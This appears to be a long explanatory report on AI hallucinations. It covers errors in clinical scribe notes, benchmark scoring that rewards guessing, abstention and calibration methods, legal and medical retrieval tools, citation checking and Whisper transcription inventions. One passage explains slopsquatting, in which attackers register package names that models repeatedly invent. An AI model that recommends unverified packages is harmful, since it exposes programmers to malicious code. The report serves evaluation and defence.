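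Asgari and colleagues classed an error as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. By this definition, 44% of the hallucinations and 17% of the omissions were major. They conclude that hallucinations are more likely to cause harm, which may be true of any single error. Overall, however, omissions posed a greater risk to patients, because the notes contained 286 major omissions and only 84 major hallucinations.

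The 1.47% figure is an average over 18 experiments, most of which tested different ways of prompting a 2023 version of GPT-4, so it doesn't describe any particular product. One experiment produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations in 25 notes, and another produced three. One used notes written by clinicians, and another started from a deliberately flawed note. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, a company that makes AI scribes.

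For patient safety, the most useful figure is usually the share of notes with at least one critical error, because it approximates the chance that a patient's record contains something dangerous. The share of notes with any error can be too crude for comparing products. In the notes from real use that Gupta and colleagues studied, the model detected at least one hallucination in 86% of notes and at least one omission in 97%. When the shares are this high, a product could halve its errors and hardly change them, so an audit should also report the number of errors per note.

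### When an audit finds nothing

Suppose a hospital checks 300 randomly chosen notes for serious errors and finds none. If the true share of notes with such an error is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is 22% when p is 0.5% and 4.9% when p is 1%. The hospital can therefore rule out rates above about 1% at 95% confidence, but not lower rates. Among 10,000 notes, about 100 could still contain a serious error.

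When no errors are found, dividing 3 by the number of outputs checked gives a quick estimate of this limit. It takes about 3,000 notes without an error to bring the limit down to 0.1%. If the hospital finds one error among its 300 notes, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

The calculation assumes that the reviewers notice every serious error. If they notice only half, the limit doubles to about 2%, or 200 notes in 10,000. A hospital can't learn its reviewers' detection rate from a sample in which they reported no errors, because careless reviewers would also report none.

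A clean sample is also much weaker evidence about any small group of notes. If only 30 of the 300 came from telephone consultations, the true error rate for those could be almost 10%. The hospital would do better to sample telephone notes separately and check more of them. The result applies only to the version of the software that wrote the notes. Fox and colleagues could not obtain a version number for any of the three products they tested, so a hospital may not know when an update has made its audit outdated.

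## Getting the model to abstain instead of guessing

If a model says "I don't know" instead of guessing wrong, a reviewer has one fewer error to catch. Simply asking it to do so may not work. OpenAI's 2025 preprint describes a test in which DeepSeek-V3 was asked three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, as his birthday is in the autumn.

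### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Most benchmarks that developers use to compare models report accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly. A wrong answer and an abstention both score zero, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Even guessing a birthday, which is right about once in 365 tries, gives a higher expected score than answering "I don't know." Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining never gives the best expected score under this kind of grading, whatever the model believes about the right answer.

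"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten influential benchmarks and found only one, WildBench, that gives any credit for admitting uncertainty. Under WildBench's 10-point scale, an answer that doesn't help the user should get 3 or 4, and a fair answer with problems such as hallucinations should get 5 or 6, so an honest "I don't know" may score lower than a hallucination.

Tests of two OpenAI models by Kalai and colleagues show how accuracy can mislead. They asked each model the 4,326 short factual questions in SimpleQA twice, first with no added instructions and then with a note that only correct answers earn credit, so the model should guess if unsure.

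| Model | Prompt | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | Plain question | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | Plain question | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | Told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini | Told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

On the plain questions, o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini but makes almost four times as many errors. When both models guess, GPT-5-mini is slightly more accurate, so its lower accuracy on the plain questions came from abstaining rather than from knowing less. Abstaining lost it about 6 correct answers per 100 questions and prevented about 56 wrong ones.

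It is harder to show that benchmarks cause models to guess. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers choose their data and training methods partly to raise benchmark scores, so models always answer as if they were taking an exam. This is plausible, but they did not train a model under two scoring rules and compare the results. A developer can also release a cautious model while most benchmarks still reward guessing, as OpenAI did with GPT-5-mini. OpenAI thinks that adding a few hallucination tests will have little effect when hundreds of other tests measure accuracy, and wants the main benchmarks to change their scoring.

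### How likely an answer must be

Suppose a correct answer scores 1, an abstention scores 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. If an answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − L(1 − p)

This is greater than zero, the score for abstaining, only if

p > L/(1 + L)

Ordinary accuracy has no penalty for wrong answers, so the confidence threshold for answering is zero. A penalty of 1 raises the threshold to 50%, a penalty of 3 to 75% and a penalty of 9 to 90%. If the penalty is 3, an answer with a 70% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.7 − 3 × 0.3 = −0.2, so the model should abstain. A test can create the same incentive without a penalty by giving partial credit for abstaining. If "I don't know" earns 0.75 points, the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 75%.

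The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on what the answer is for. Kalai and colleagues point out that making up an acronym's expansion does less damage than giving a false capacity limit for an elevator. If a wrong allergy entry in a clinical note does 19 times as much harm as a correct one does good, an AI scribe should fill in the entry only when it is more than 95% confident. It should therefore leave the allergy entry blank far more often than it would the duration of a cough. A single penalty is still crude because it treats all wrong answers alike, even though overstating an elevator's capacity is worse than understating it.

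A question alone usually doesn't show how serious a mistake would be, so Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubrics", which state the scoring rule alongside the question. A good model should then guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high.

### Testing a consistency check and stated penalties

To see whether this would work, they tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA in February 2026, with default settings. They also tried a simple way of reducing hallucinations. The model answers the question twice, independently, and then judges whether the two answers are consistent. If they are, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains.

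The table shows the results when the prompt did not mention scoring. Each share of wrong answers is the model's accuracy minus its score with a penalty of 1, so it may be off by a point.

| Model | Correct, no check | Correct, with check | Wrong, no check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
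| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the errors for three of the models and a third for Claude Opus 4.5. It also lowered the accuracy of all four, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. Gemini 3 Pro lost about 10 correct answers per 100 questions and avoided about 19 wrong ones, so the check is worthwhile if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about half the credit for a correct one. An even smaller penalty would justify the check for the other three models.

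When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the check improved the scores of all four models at every penalty tested (0, 1, 3 and 9). The result at a penalty of 0 is weaker evidence for the check, because the model picked the better of its two answers when they disagreed instead of abstaining. This raised accuracy by one or two percentage points. At a penalty of 1, the model abstained when its answers disagreed, and the scores rose by 3 to 12 points per 100 questions.

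Stating the penalty in the prompt also helped without the check. With a penalty of 1, it raised Grok 4's score from 2 to 22 points per 100 questions and GPT-5's from 5 to 18. The models generally abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering.

A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers given were correct, even though the prompt made answering worthwhile only above 75% confidence. A hospital that wants 90% reliability therefore can't get it just by writing "answer only if you are 90% sure". It would have to measure how often the answers are correct at several stated thresholds, then choose one that gives the reliability it needs. The hospital would have to make this choice for its staff because, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge,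 users rarely specify a threshold.

### Measuring disagreement in meaning

Asking twice is the cheapest way of using disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. Semantic entropy, which Simhi and colleagues used to identify confident errors, is more thorough. Suppose a user asks in which year a regulator approved a drug. The method has five steps:

1. Sample several answers, say ten, with some randomness.
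2. Group the answers by meaning. Another model judges whether each of two answers implies the other, so "2019" and "The approval came in 2019" go together.
3. Calculate the share of answers in each group.
4. Calculate the entropy, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share in group i.
5. Abstain if the entropy is above a threshold, chosen beforehand on questions with known answers.

If all ten answers give the same year, the entropy is zero. If five answers give one year, three give another and two give a third, the entropy is about 1.03. Grouping the answers by meaning matters because a model can phrase one fact in many ways, and comparing only the words would count this variation as uncertainty.

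In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) tested the method on 30 combinations of models and tasks. Given one wrong answer and one right answer chosen at random, the wrong one had the higher entropy 79% of the time on average, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The method is useful but far from reliable, and it requires the model to generate about ten times as much text as a single answer, plus the comparisons between answers.

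### Reading confidence from internal activity

Researchers can detect a model's uncertainty from its internal activity, without having it answer the same question repeatedly. As the model writes each word or word fragment, it computes thousands of numbers, called activations, at each of its layers. Researchers collect many answers, label each as right or wrong, and record the activations from one layer. They use this data to train a detector called a probe. The simplest probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the answer is wrong. It can then score new text while the model is still writing it, with little extra computation.

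In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) applied this to long answers. They used web search to label which names, dates and citations in a text were invented, then trained detectors to spot these from the activations. On Llama 3.3 70B, the detectors scored 0.90 on the ranking measure just described, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy. This is a large gain, and long answers are closer to how people use these systems than trivia questions are.

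The detection rate depends on where the user sets the threshold, so a ranking score of 0.90 does not mean a detection rate of 90%. A lower threshold catches more inventions but also causes more false alarms.

### Training for calibrated confidence

Developers can also train the model to state how confident it is. The model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. The bound on once-seen facts relies on a different kind of calibration, in which the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training text. A model can lose that match in later training and still state its confidence accurately.

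In ordinary reinforcement learning on questions with known answers, the model earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever confidence it states. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model give both an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward is

c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second term, called the Brier score, is a penalty for misjudging one's confidence. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. If the model claims certainty, it loses nothing when it is right and a full point when it is wrong, so its expected reward is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If it states 60%, the expected penalty falls to 0.24 and the expected reward rises to 0.36.

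The expected reward is highest when q equals the true probability p, and it is then p². Since p² rises with p, the model still does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right, and it can't gain by giving a bad answer with honestly low confidence. Damani and colleagues found that this training substantially improved calibration without reducing accuracy, including on kinds of questions not used in training, while ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse.

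Calibration alone doesn't prevent hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues note that a model that was always wrong and always stated 0% confidence would be perfectly calibrated. Someone has to use the confidence to decide which answers to accept, for instance by having the software withhold any answer whose confidence is below the threshold for the task. Showing users the confidence and letting them decide is riskier, because some ignore low-confidence warnings.

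What a model is trained on also affects how often it hallucinates. The OpenAI preprint cites research in which training a model on new facts at first reduced its hallucination rate and later increased it.

### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes what it calls a hallucination rate, based on difficult questions in subjects such as law, health and software engineering. The current version has 3,000 questions, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the rate as wrong answers as a share of all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and abstentions. The rate therefore measures guessing, or how often a model gives a wrong answer when it can't give the right one.

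The rates below come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers.

| Model | Effort setting | Guessing rate | Month |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Max | 59% | November |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Max | 55% | November |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Max | 50% | October |
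| GPT-6 Astra | Max | 50% | October |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% | October |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% | October |

A guessing rate of 59% means that, of the questions a model did not get right, it answered 59% wrongly and abstained on the rest. It does not mean that 59% of all its answers are wrong. Suppose two models are each asked 100 questions. The first gets 90 right and 6 wrong and abstains on 4, so its guessing rate is 6/10, or 60%. The second gets 40 right and 12 wrong and abstains on 48, so its guessing rate is 12/60, or 20%. The second model has a lower guessing rate but gives twice as many wrong answers, and 23% of the answers it gives are wrong, compared with about 6% for the first.

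Something similar happens with real models. On the company's leaderboard, Claude Fable 5.2 at max effort has the highest accuracy, 79%, and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the model answers about 12% of the questions wrongly, and its guessing rate is about 57%. Claude Opus 5.5 has a lower guessing rate, 50%, but it answers about 17% of the questions wrongly, based on its net score of 48.

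Which model is best depends on how serious an error is. Fable 5.2 leads on the net score, which uses a penalty of 1. A rough calculation from the published figures puts Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon all between about 40 and 45 at a penalty of 3. At a penalty of 9, Argon would lead with about 29, followed by Carbon with about 16, while Fable 5.2 would score about −29. This assumes that the models would answer the same way if the prompt stated the higher penalty, but they might well abstain more.

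A low guessing rate doesn't show that a model is useful either. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third lowest rate on the leaderboard, at 8%. This fits OpenAI's observation that it can be easier for a small model to identify questions it can't answer. The leaderboard's questions are deliberately hard, and those that models had largely mastered were removed, so these rates don't directly apply to ordinary use.

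Guessing rates have fallen a good deal, but not steadily. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate on an older version of the test fell from 92% to 51% at max effort with the release of GPT-6 Astra. Accuracy rose modestly at the same time, so the drop in guessing did not reduce the number of correct answers. On the current version, the rate rose from 50% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

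Other figures called hallucination rates can measure something different. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then gave 2% within hours. Anyone comparing suppliers has to ask what each rate is a percentage of and which questions it covers.

At least one prominent ranking now gives models a reason to abstain. Artificial Analysis (2026) bases 10% of its overall ranking, the Intelligence Index, on accuracy on this test and 5% on avoiding hallucination, with the other 85% coming from other tests. If a model knows half the answers and abstains on the rest, a few extra guesses would raise its combined score on the two measures only if more than half of them were right.

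### What abstention costs

Every method that withholds uncertain answers also withholds some correct ones. In the SimpleQA experiment, the share of answers withheld by the consistency check that were correct ranged from about a fifth for GPT-5 (about 7 of every 37) to about a third for Gemini 3 Pro (about 10 of every 29).

The harm from abstaining depends on what the user does next. Someone who gets no answer about a drug interaction may call a pharmacist, which is probably better than relying on a guess. Or they may ask another chatbot that guesses more readily, in which case the first model's abstention has not protected them. An AI scribe that abstains silently leaves information out of the clinical note, so it should at least record that a patient's answer about an allergy was unclear.

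A model that is unsure can also give a less specific answer instead of abstaining. The OpenAI preprint contrasts "September 30" with "Sometime in autumn" as answers to a question about a date. The vaguer answer is more likely to be true and may be all the user needs. Most tests of abstention can't reward this, because they sort answers into correct, wrong and not attempted.

### Errors that a model repeats

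After the consistency check, 9% of Gemini 3 Pro's answers and 20% of Claude Opus 4.5's were still wrong. In these cases the model had judged its two answers consistent. Some of those judgments may have been mistaken, but other cases probably reflect misconceptions the model has learned, for which semantic entropy would be close to zero. Farquhar and colleagues accept this limit, and designed their method for errors that vary from one attempt to the next.

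Probes of a model's internal activity may do better, because that activity can differ between right and wrong answers even when the answers look equally certain. In Simhi and colleagues' tests on confident errors, probes did best but still missed some. If the model learned a falsehood the same way it learned true facts, there may be no difference to detect.

Calibration doesn't identify which answers are wrong either, because it describes average accuracy across many answers. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 1,000 answers with 95% confidence. About 50 of them are wrong, and the stated confidence doesn't distinguish those 50 from the rest. If the model abstained whenever its confidence was below 99%, it would withhold the wrong answers along with about 950 correct ones.

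Once a system withholds answers that change when the model is asked the same question again, most of the remaining errors are ones the model repeats. A user who checks one of these false answers by asking again will probably get the same answer, and may trust it more as a result.

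## Tying answers to sources and checking the citations

Comparing an answer with a reliable document can expose even errors that a model repeats. Many products therefore have the model look up documents before it answers, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. This gives the model facts missing from its training data and gives the reader sources to check. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested legal research tools of this kind while LexisNexis was advertising "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". The study, published in a law journal in 2025, found hallucinations in 17% to 33% of answers, depending on the product.

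### From the question to the citation

A basic system works in five steps:

1. Query: the software turns the user's question into a search.
2. Search: it compares the query with an index of documents. Usually it converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts on similar subjects get similar numbers.
3. Selection: it picks a few passages and adds them to the model's prompt.
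4. Writing: the model composes an answer from the question and the passages.
5. Citation: the model, or a separate program, attaches sources to the statements.

An error can enter at any of these steps. For example, Magesh and colleagues posed a bar exam question about whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a fatal plane crash. Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI retrieved material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases. The issue was negligence, which a lawyer would have recognized before searching.

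Searches based on similarity can also match terms that merely sound alike. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, Lexis+ AI relied on a source that defined moral turpitude, an unrelated term. When asked for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, it returned a real case called *Luther v. Locke*.

When a system selects passages from a document, it can leave out context needed to understand them. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against sleeping on state land as if it were in force, and cited the case in which the state's Supreme Court struck it down. The description came from an earlier part of the judgment. The model may not have received the part with the ruling, or may have received it and failed to use it. Outsiders can't tell which, because these products show the documents they retrieved but not the passages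 the model received.

A model can also misread a suitable passage. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research wrote that a court had recognized players' intellectual property in the online game *Second Life*, but the passage described an announcement by the defendant, the company that ran the game.

Citations can go wrong even when a vendor tries to make them safer. Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing anything. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software added citations after writing the text and left out those to overruled cases, which would leave the claims that most needed checking without a citation.

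Even an accurate quotation can mislead. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026), Afane, Hariri and colleagues tested STARA, a research tool for searching statutes, on how states calculate unemployment benefits. Its answer for Michigan was that the state "uses a weekly wage method", and it correctly reported the rule from the state's code. But the code keeps that rule as a historical record, and it covers only benefit years that began before October 2000, a date the answer included.

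### How often legal research tools go wrong

Magesh and colleagues wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so that they could not pick the ones that made the tools look bad. Eighty were general research questions, 70 depended on the place or date, 30 asked for simple facts about cases and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers graded every answer by hand. A fourth person, working only from the written rules, regraded a sample of 48 answers and agreed with the original grades on 85% of them.

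An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support the claim. Citing an overruled case as current law also counted as a hallucination. Refusals counted as incomplete, as did correct answers without citations. The last three columns of the table show what contributed to the hallucinated answers, and a single answer can have more than one cause.

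| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Poor search | Inapplicable source | Faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 47% | 38% | 28% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 20% | 23% | 61% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 34% | 34% | 49% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI both had a hallucination rate of 17%, but they were not equally reliable. Ask Practical Law AI drew on a much smaller library and gave few complete answers. About 45% of its complete answers contained a hallucination, compared with about 21% for Lexis+ AI. A better search would have helped Lexis+ AI most, while Westlaw's tool often found suitable documents but misread them.

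All three hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without retrieval. The questions were deliberately difficult, so the rates do not show how often lawyers get a bad answer in ordinary work. The results are also old, since the researchers ran the tests between March and May 2024. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* points out that the study does not cover Lexis's Protégé, released in January 2025, or Westlaw's CoCounsel, released that August. Nobody appears to have published results from repeating the test on these products. beSpacific (2026) mentions an April 2026 appeals court decision that found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel, but an error rate cannot be estimated from one brief.

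In a later study, Afane and colleagues tested both companies' survey tools on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance. Westlaw's tool was right 58% of the time and Lexis's 64%. Answering "yes" to every question would have scored 50%. Westlaw's tool said "yes" far too often, while Lexis's found only 29% of the provisions it should have found. Lexis's tool also changed 12 of 24 answers when the researchers asked about three states at a time instead of all states at once.

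STARA, which some of the same researchers had helped to develop, scored 83%. The answer key came from lawyers at the US Department of Labor, and 135 of STARA's 181 apparent false positives were provisions that the lawyers had missed. Correcting for this raised STARA's score to 92%. The researchers did not recheck all of the commercial tools' answers, but on three sample questions only 5 of Westlaw's 47 apparent false positives and 3 of Lexis's 8 were correct. If those proportions held for the other questions, both tools would gain only a few points. Westlaw's tool was at some disadvantage because it accepted only 300 characters per query, so the researchers had to cut the background information.

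Vals AI's October 2025 report, *VLAIR*, is more favorable. Lawyers and law librarians graded answers to about 200 research questions without knowing who or what had written them. Three specialized products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, scored 78% to 81% for accuracy, and ChatGPT with web search scored 80%. For the quality of their sources, the specialized products scored an average of 6 points higher than ChatGPT. On the overall score, which combined accuracy, sources and presentation, all four products scored 74% to 78%, compared with 69% for lawyers working without generative AI.

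These scores don't show that the problem Magesh and colleagues found has shrunk, because the questions, grading and products were all different. Vals AI tests only vendors that agree to take part, and lets them withdraw before publication. LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) lists neither Thomson Reuters nor LexisNexis among the participants. Thomson Reuters published its own comparison in July 2026, but its staff wrote the 53 questions and a model graded the answers. There is still no good independent figure for how often the current version of either major product misstates a case.

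### When retrieval makes medical answers worse

Retrieval does not necessarily improve an answer. For *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025), Kim, Sohn and colleagues had 18 medical experts evaluate 800 answers to 200 questions, half from patients and half in the style of a US medical licensing exam. GPT-4o and the small open model Llama 3.1 8B each answered every question with and without retrieval. The experts made more than 80,000 judgments of the retrieved passages, the citations and the individual statements.

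The system retrieved 16 passages per question. Only 21.8% of these passages contained any of the facts needed for a good answer, and for 31% of the questions, none did. For a question about whether poison ivy is contagious, the system retrieved passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, which Llama used in its answer.

The models then made poor use of the search results. GPT-4o cited just under half of the relevant passages it received, and fewer than half of the retrieved passages it cited were relevant. In one answer, it called 400 mg the safest single dose of ibuprofen, but the study it cited had only used that dose and had not examined its safety.

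With retrieval, the share of GPT-4o's answers that the experts rated factual fell from 68% to 62%. Llama's share fell from 39.5% to 38.5%, which is too small a change to mean much. The experts agreed only moderately on what was factual, so the size of GPT-4o's drop is uncertain too, but retrieval clearly didn't make either model's answers much more factual.

Retrieval also seems to cause omissions. When the search found no support for an essential fact, Llama included that fact 39% of the time, compared with 47% when it answered the same questions without retrieval. The model apparently stuck to the retrieved passages and left out facts it would otherwise have included.

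Kim, Sohn and colleagues then tried to improve retrieval by having the model reason about the question before searching and by using the experts' ratings to train a filter that removed irrelevant passages. On 1,278 published clinical cases, Llama was 5 points more accurate with these changes than with no retrieval. The newer GPT-5.4 was 5 points less accurate with ordinary retrieval than with none, and 1 point less accurate with the improved version. A strong model may already have learned most of what the textbooks contain, so the passages add little and can distract it.

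These tests mostly cover established medical knowledge. Training can't supply a model with a hospital's own protocols, last month's guideline or a patient's record, so retrieval probably helps much more with questions that depend on them. A hospital could measure the benefit by running its own questions through the same model with and without retrieval, and repeating the comparison whenever the model or the document collection changes.

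### Checking that a source exists

Verifying a citation means checking that the source exists, that it contains the claim attributed to it, and that it settles the question. A program can check that the source exists by looking it up in a complete index.

Software packages are the clearest case. Programmers install ready-made packages of code by name from public registries, such as PyPI for Python. Coding models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. Looking up a package in the registry shows definitively whether it can be installed from there. A programmer who skips the lookup usually just gets an error message.

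Anyone can register an unused package name. An attacker can put many programming questions to a popular model, note which invented names keep coming up, and publish malicious code under one of them. The next programmer who follows the model's advice installs that code. Security researchers call this slopsquatting. It works best with errors that a model repeats, because the attacker has to guess which name other users will see. Once the attacker has registered the name, checking only that the package exists will not catch the problem. A company is better protected if it allows only packages that someone has already approved, or at least holds back any that are new and have few users.

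Legal citations are harder to look up because US case law has no complete free index. In *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), Liu, Stammbach and Henderson gave AI agents access to web search and CourtListener, a large free collection of court opinions. The test included 132 genuine citations that could not be found on CourtListener. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 66% of these as hallucinated, and GPT-5 flagged 25%. GPT-5 did better partly because it looked elsewhere before classifying a citation. People who represent themselves in court face the same difficulty, since they are the least likely to subscribe to a commercial database. In Canada, a free public database covers nearly all judgments since 2001, and one tribunal has said that checking a case takes only a simple search.

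An index can also contain fabricated text. When the judge in *Mata v. Avianca* attached one of ChatGPT's invented opinions to the sanctions order, Westlaw and Lexis both initially included the opinion's full text and added links to its citations, according to UNC Law Library. They replaced the text with an image within days.

A citation check has to compare the case name as well as the reference. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a model cited "995 F.2d 348" for a case about grand jury subpoenas, but that reference belongs to *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* They asked eight generations of ChatGPT models to draft legal documents and counted citations that did not exist or had the wrong case name. The share of these citations fell from about 25% with early GPT-3.5 models to 1.2% with a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.6% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Newer models also cited more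 cases per document, so there were more citations to check.

### Checking what the source says

Deciding whether a source supports a claim requires interpreting both. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, tested how well models do this for US cases. Verma took real citations from court opinions and briefs and altered some of them, either replacing the case or changing only the page number. The model received the paragraph containing the citation and the text of the cited page, and had to say whether the page supported the claim.

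The 14 model configurations caught 93% to 100% of the citations to an unrelated case. When only the page was wrong, they caught 37% to 61% of the errors in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. They tended to accept any page on the right topic. In the opinions, GPT-4o caught the most wrong pages but flagged 35% of the valid citations. Claude Opus 4.6 caught the fewest wrong pages and flagged only 4% of the valid citations. Explicitly instructing the models to check the cited page raised detection but caused more false alarms.

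A wrong page number is often harmless, since the right passage may be a few pages away. Legal analysts who labeled a sample also disagreed with the expected answer 12% to 16% of the time, so some of the altered citations may have been acceptable. The newest models in the test date from early 2026, and current ones may do better. But confusing a passage on the right subject with one that supports the claim is the same mistake that leads to misgrounding.

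Liu and colleagues inserted errors into excerpts from briefs filed before 2022 and tested agents that had to find the sources themselves. GPT-5 found 84% of all errors in the test, including 95% of altered quotations, 83% of misrepresented holdings and 53% of wrong page numbers. Page numbers were hard to check partly because free copies of opinions often lack them. Only 41% of the passages GPT-5 flagged contained one of the errors. Claude Opus 4.8, in a different agent system, was right in 76% of its warnings but found only 63% of the errors. Half of the excerpts from briefs contained an error, so the share of groundless warnings would be higher in ordinary filings, where errors are rarer.

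### Checking that the source settles the question

A real source can say exactly what the answer claims and still be the wrong one to rely on. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that evaluations should also consider jurisdiction, date, court, stage of the proceedings, and whether the source still has authority.

Legal databases automate part of this checking with symbols that warn when a later court has overruled a case, but the symbols can miss an answer's reliance on overruled law. In a trial run before their main test, Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI about the standard for abortion restrictions. It cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real case that had a positive symbol because no court had overturned it. But the answer relied on that case's description of an older one, *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court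 had overruled in 2022. To notice the error, a reader had to know the law already or trace the reasoning back through both cases.

The equivalent question in medicine is whether a study or guideline applies to the patient. A dose established in a trial of healthy adults may be wrong for someone with kidney disease, even if the model quotes it correctly. A program that compares the answer with the source can't detect this error unless it also has the patient's record and some way of judging which differences between the patient and the people studied matter.

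### Required fields and restricted formats

Developers can also restrict the form of an answer. At each step, the software can set to zero the probability of any word or word fragment that would break a required format, so the model can choose only from the rest. If a date must consist of a year, a month and a day, the output will always contain a valid date, but it may be the wrong one.

A badly designed format can cause fabrications. If the allergy field in a clinical note accepts only a drug name or "none", an AI scribe has to enter one of them even when the patient's reply was unintelligible. The field needs a third option, such as "not established", although the model may still fail to choose it.

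If a field requires a source, a model that has none for a claim will still have to enter something. The developer can limit the choice to the documents that the search retrieved, which makes it impossible to cite a nonexistent one. But the model can still choose a document that does not support the claim, and checking that the document exists would not catch this error. Adding "none of these documents" as an option reduces the pressure to pick one.

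A stricter design requires a quotation for every claim, and a program rejects any that does not appear word for word in the source. This rules out invented quotations and saves the reader from searching a long judgment for the relevant sentence. It would not have stopped the errors about Michigan's benefits or *Second Life*, because the model could have quoted both sources accurately. A reader would have to look at the surrounding text to see that the sentence about the game reported the defendant's words.

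## Keeping the evidence behind transcripts, images and automated steps

A reader can check a quotation from a court judgment against the judgment itself, but the evidence behind many other AI outputs is unavailable. Some AI scribes delete the recording once they have written the note. MRI scanners often discard their raw measurements after producing an image, and an AI agent may report that a task is finished without showing which files it used. Without this evidence, a reviewer can only judge whether the output is plausible, which doesn't help detect hallucinations because they are plausible by definition.

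It is also easy to keep the wrong evidence. Audits of AI-written clinical notes usually compare the note with a transcript. If the speech recognition software added a false sentence, a note that repeats it will pass the audit.

### Sentences that nobody spoke

Speech recognition models such as OpenAI's Whisper write a transcript much as a chatbot writes an answer, but they predict each word from the audio as well as the text so far. Clear speech largely determines the next word, but during silence or background noise the model relies mostly on which words usually follow one another. It should write nothing, but a model trained mainly on recordings of speech may give that option too little probability. Any false word it writes then affects the next prediction, so the model can invent a whole sentence during a pause.

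The best-known study of this problem, *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024), is now mostly of historical interest because it tested the version of Whisper that OpenAI offered in spring 2023. The researchers used nearly 40 hours of audio from interviews with 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. They cut the audio into 13,140 segments of about one sentence each and ran them through Whisper twice, a few days or weeks apart. They then read the segments where the two transcripts differed and contained more words than a human transcript, and confirmed invented text in 187 segments, or 1.4% of the total.

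In one segment the speaker mentions bread and peanut butter. The first transcript adds an instruction to combine softened butter in a mixing bowl, and the second adds one about dipping sticks in egg wash. These additions are fairly innocent, but Koenecke and colleagues classed 38% of the transcripts with invented text as harmful: 19% contained violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes, 13% made up names, relationships or health conditions, and 8% implied a false authority, for instance by sending the reader to a website. Some contained more than one kind. The researchers judged what the text could do if someone believed it, and did not track whether any transcript affected a decision.

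The 1.4% rate is probably too low for these recordings, because the method found only inventions that changed between the two runs. If Whisper had added "Thank you for watching" to the same segment both times, the comparison would have missed it. On the other hand, the recordings contained more silence than most conversations do. Segments from speakers with aphasia averaged 15.5 seconds and 12 words, compared with 7.8 seconds and 16 words for the other speakers. Inventions were more common among speakers whose recordings had a larger share of silence. The risk for patients who speak slowly or with difficulty can therefore be much higher than the average rate.

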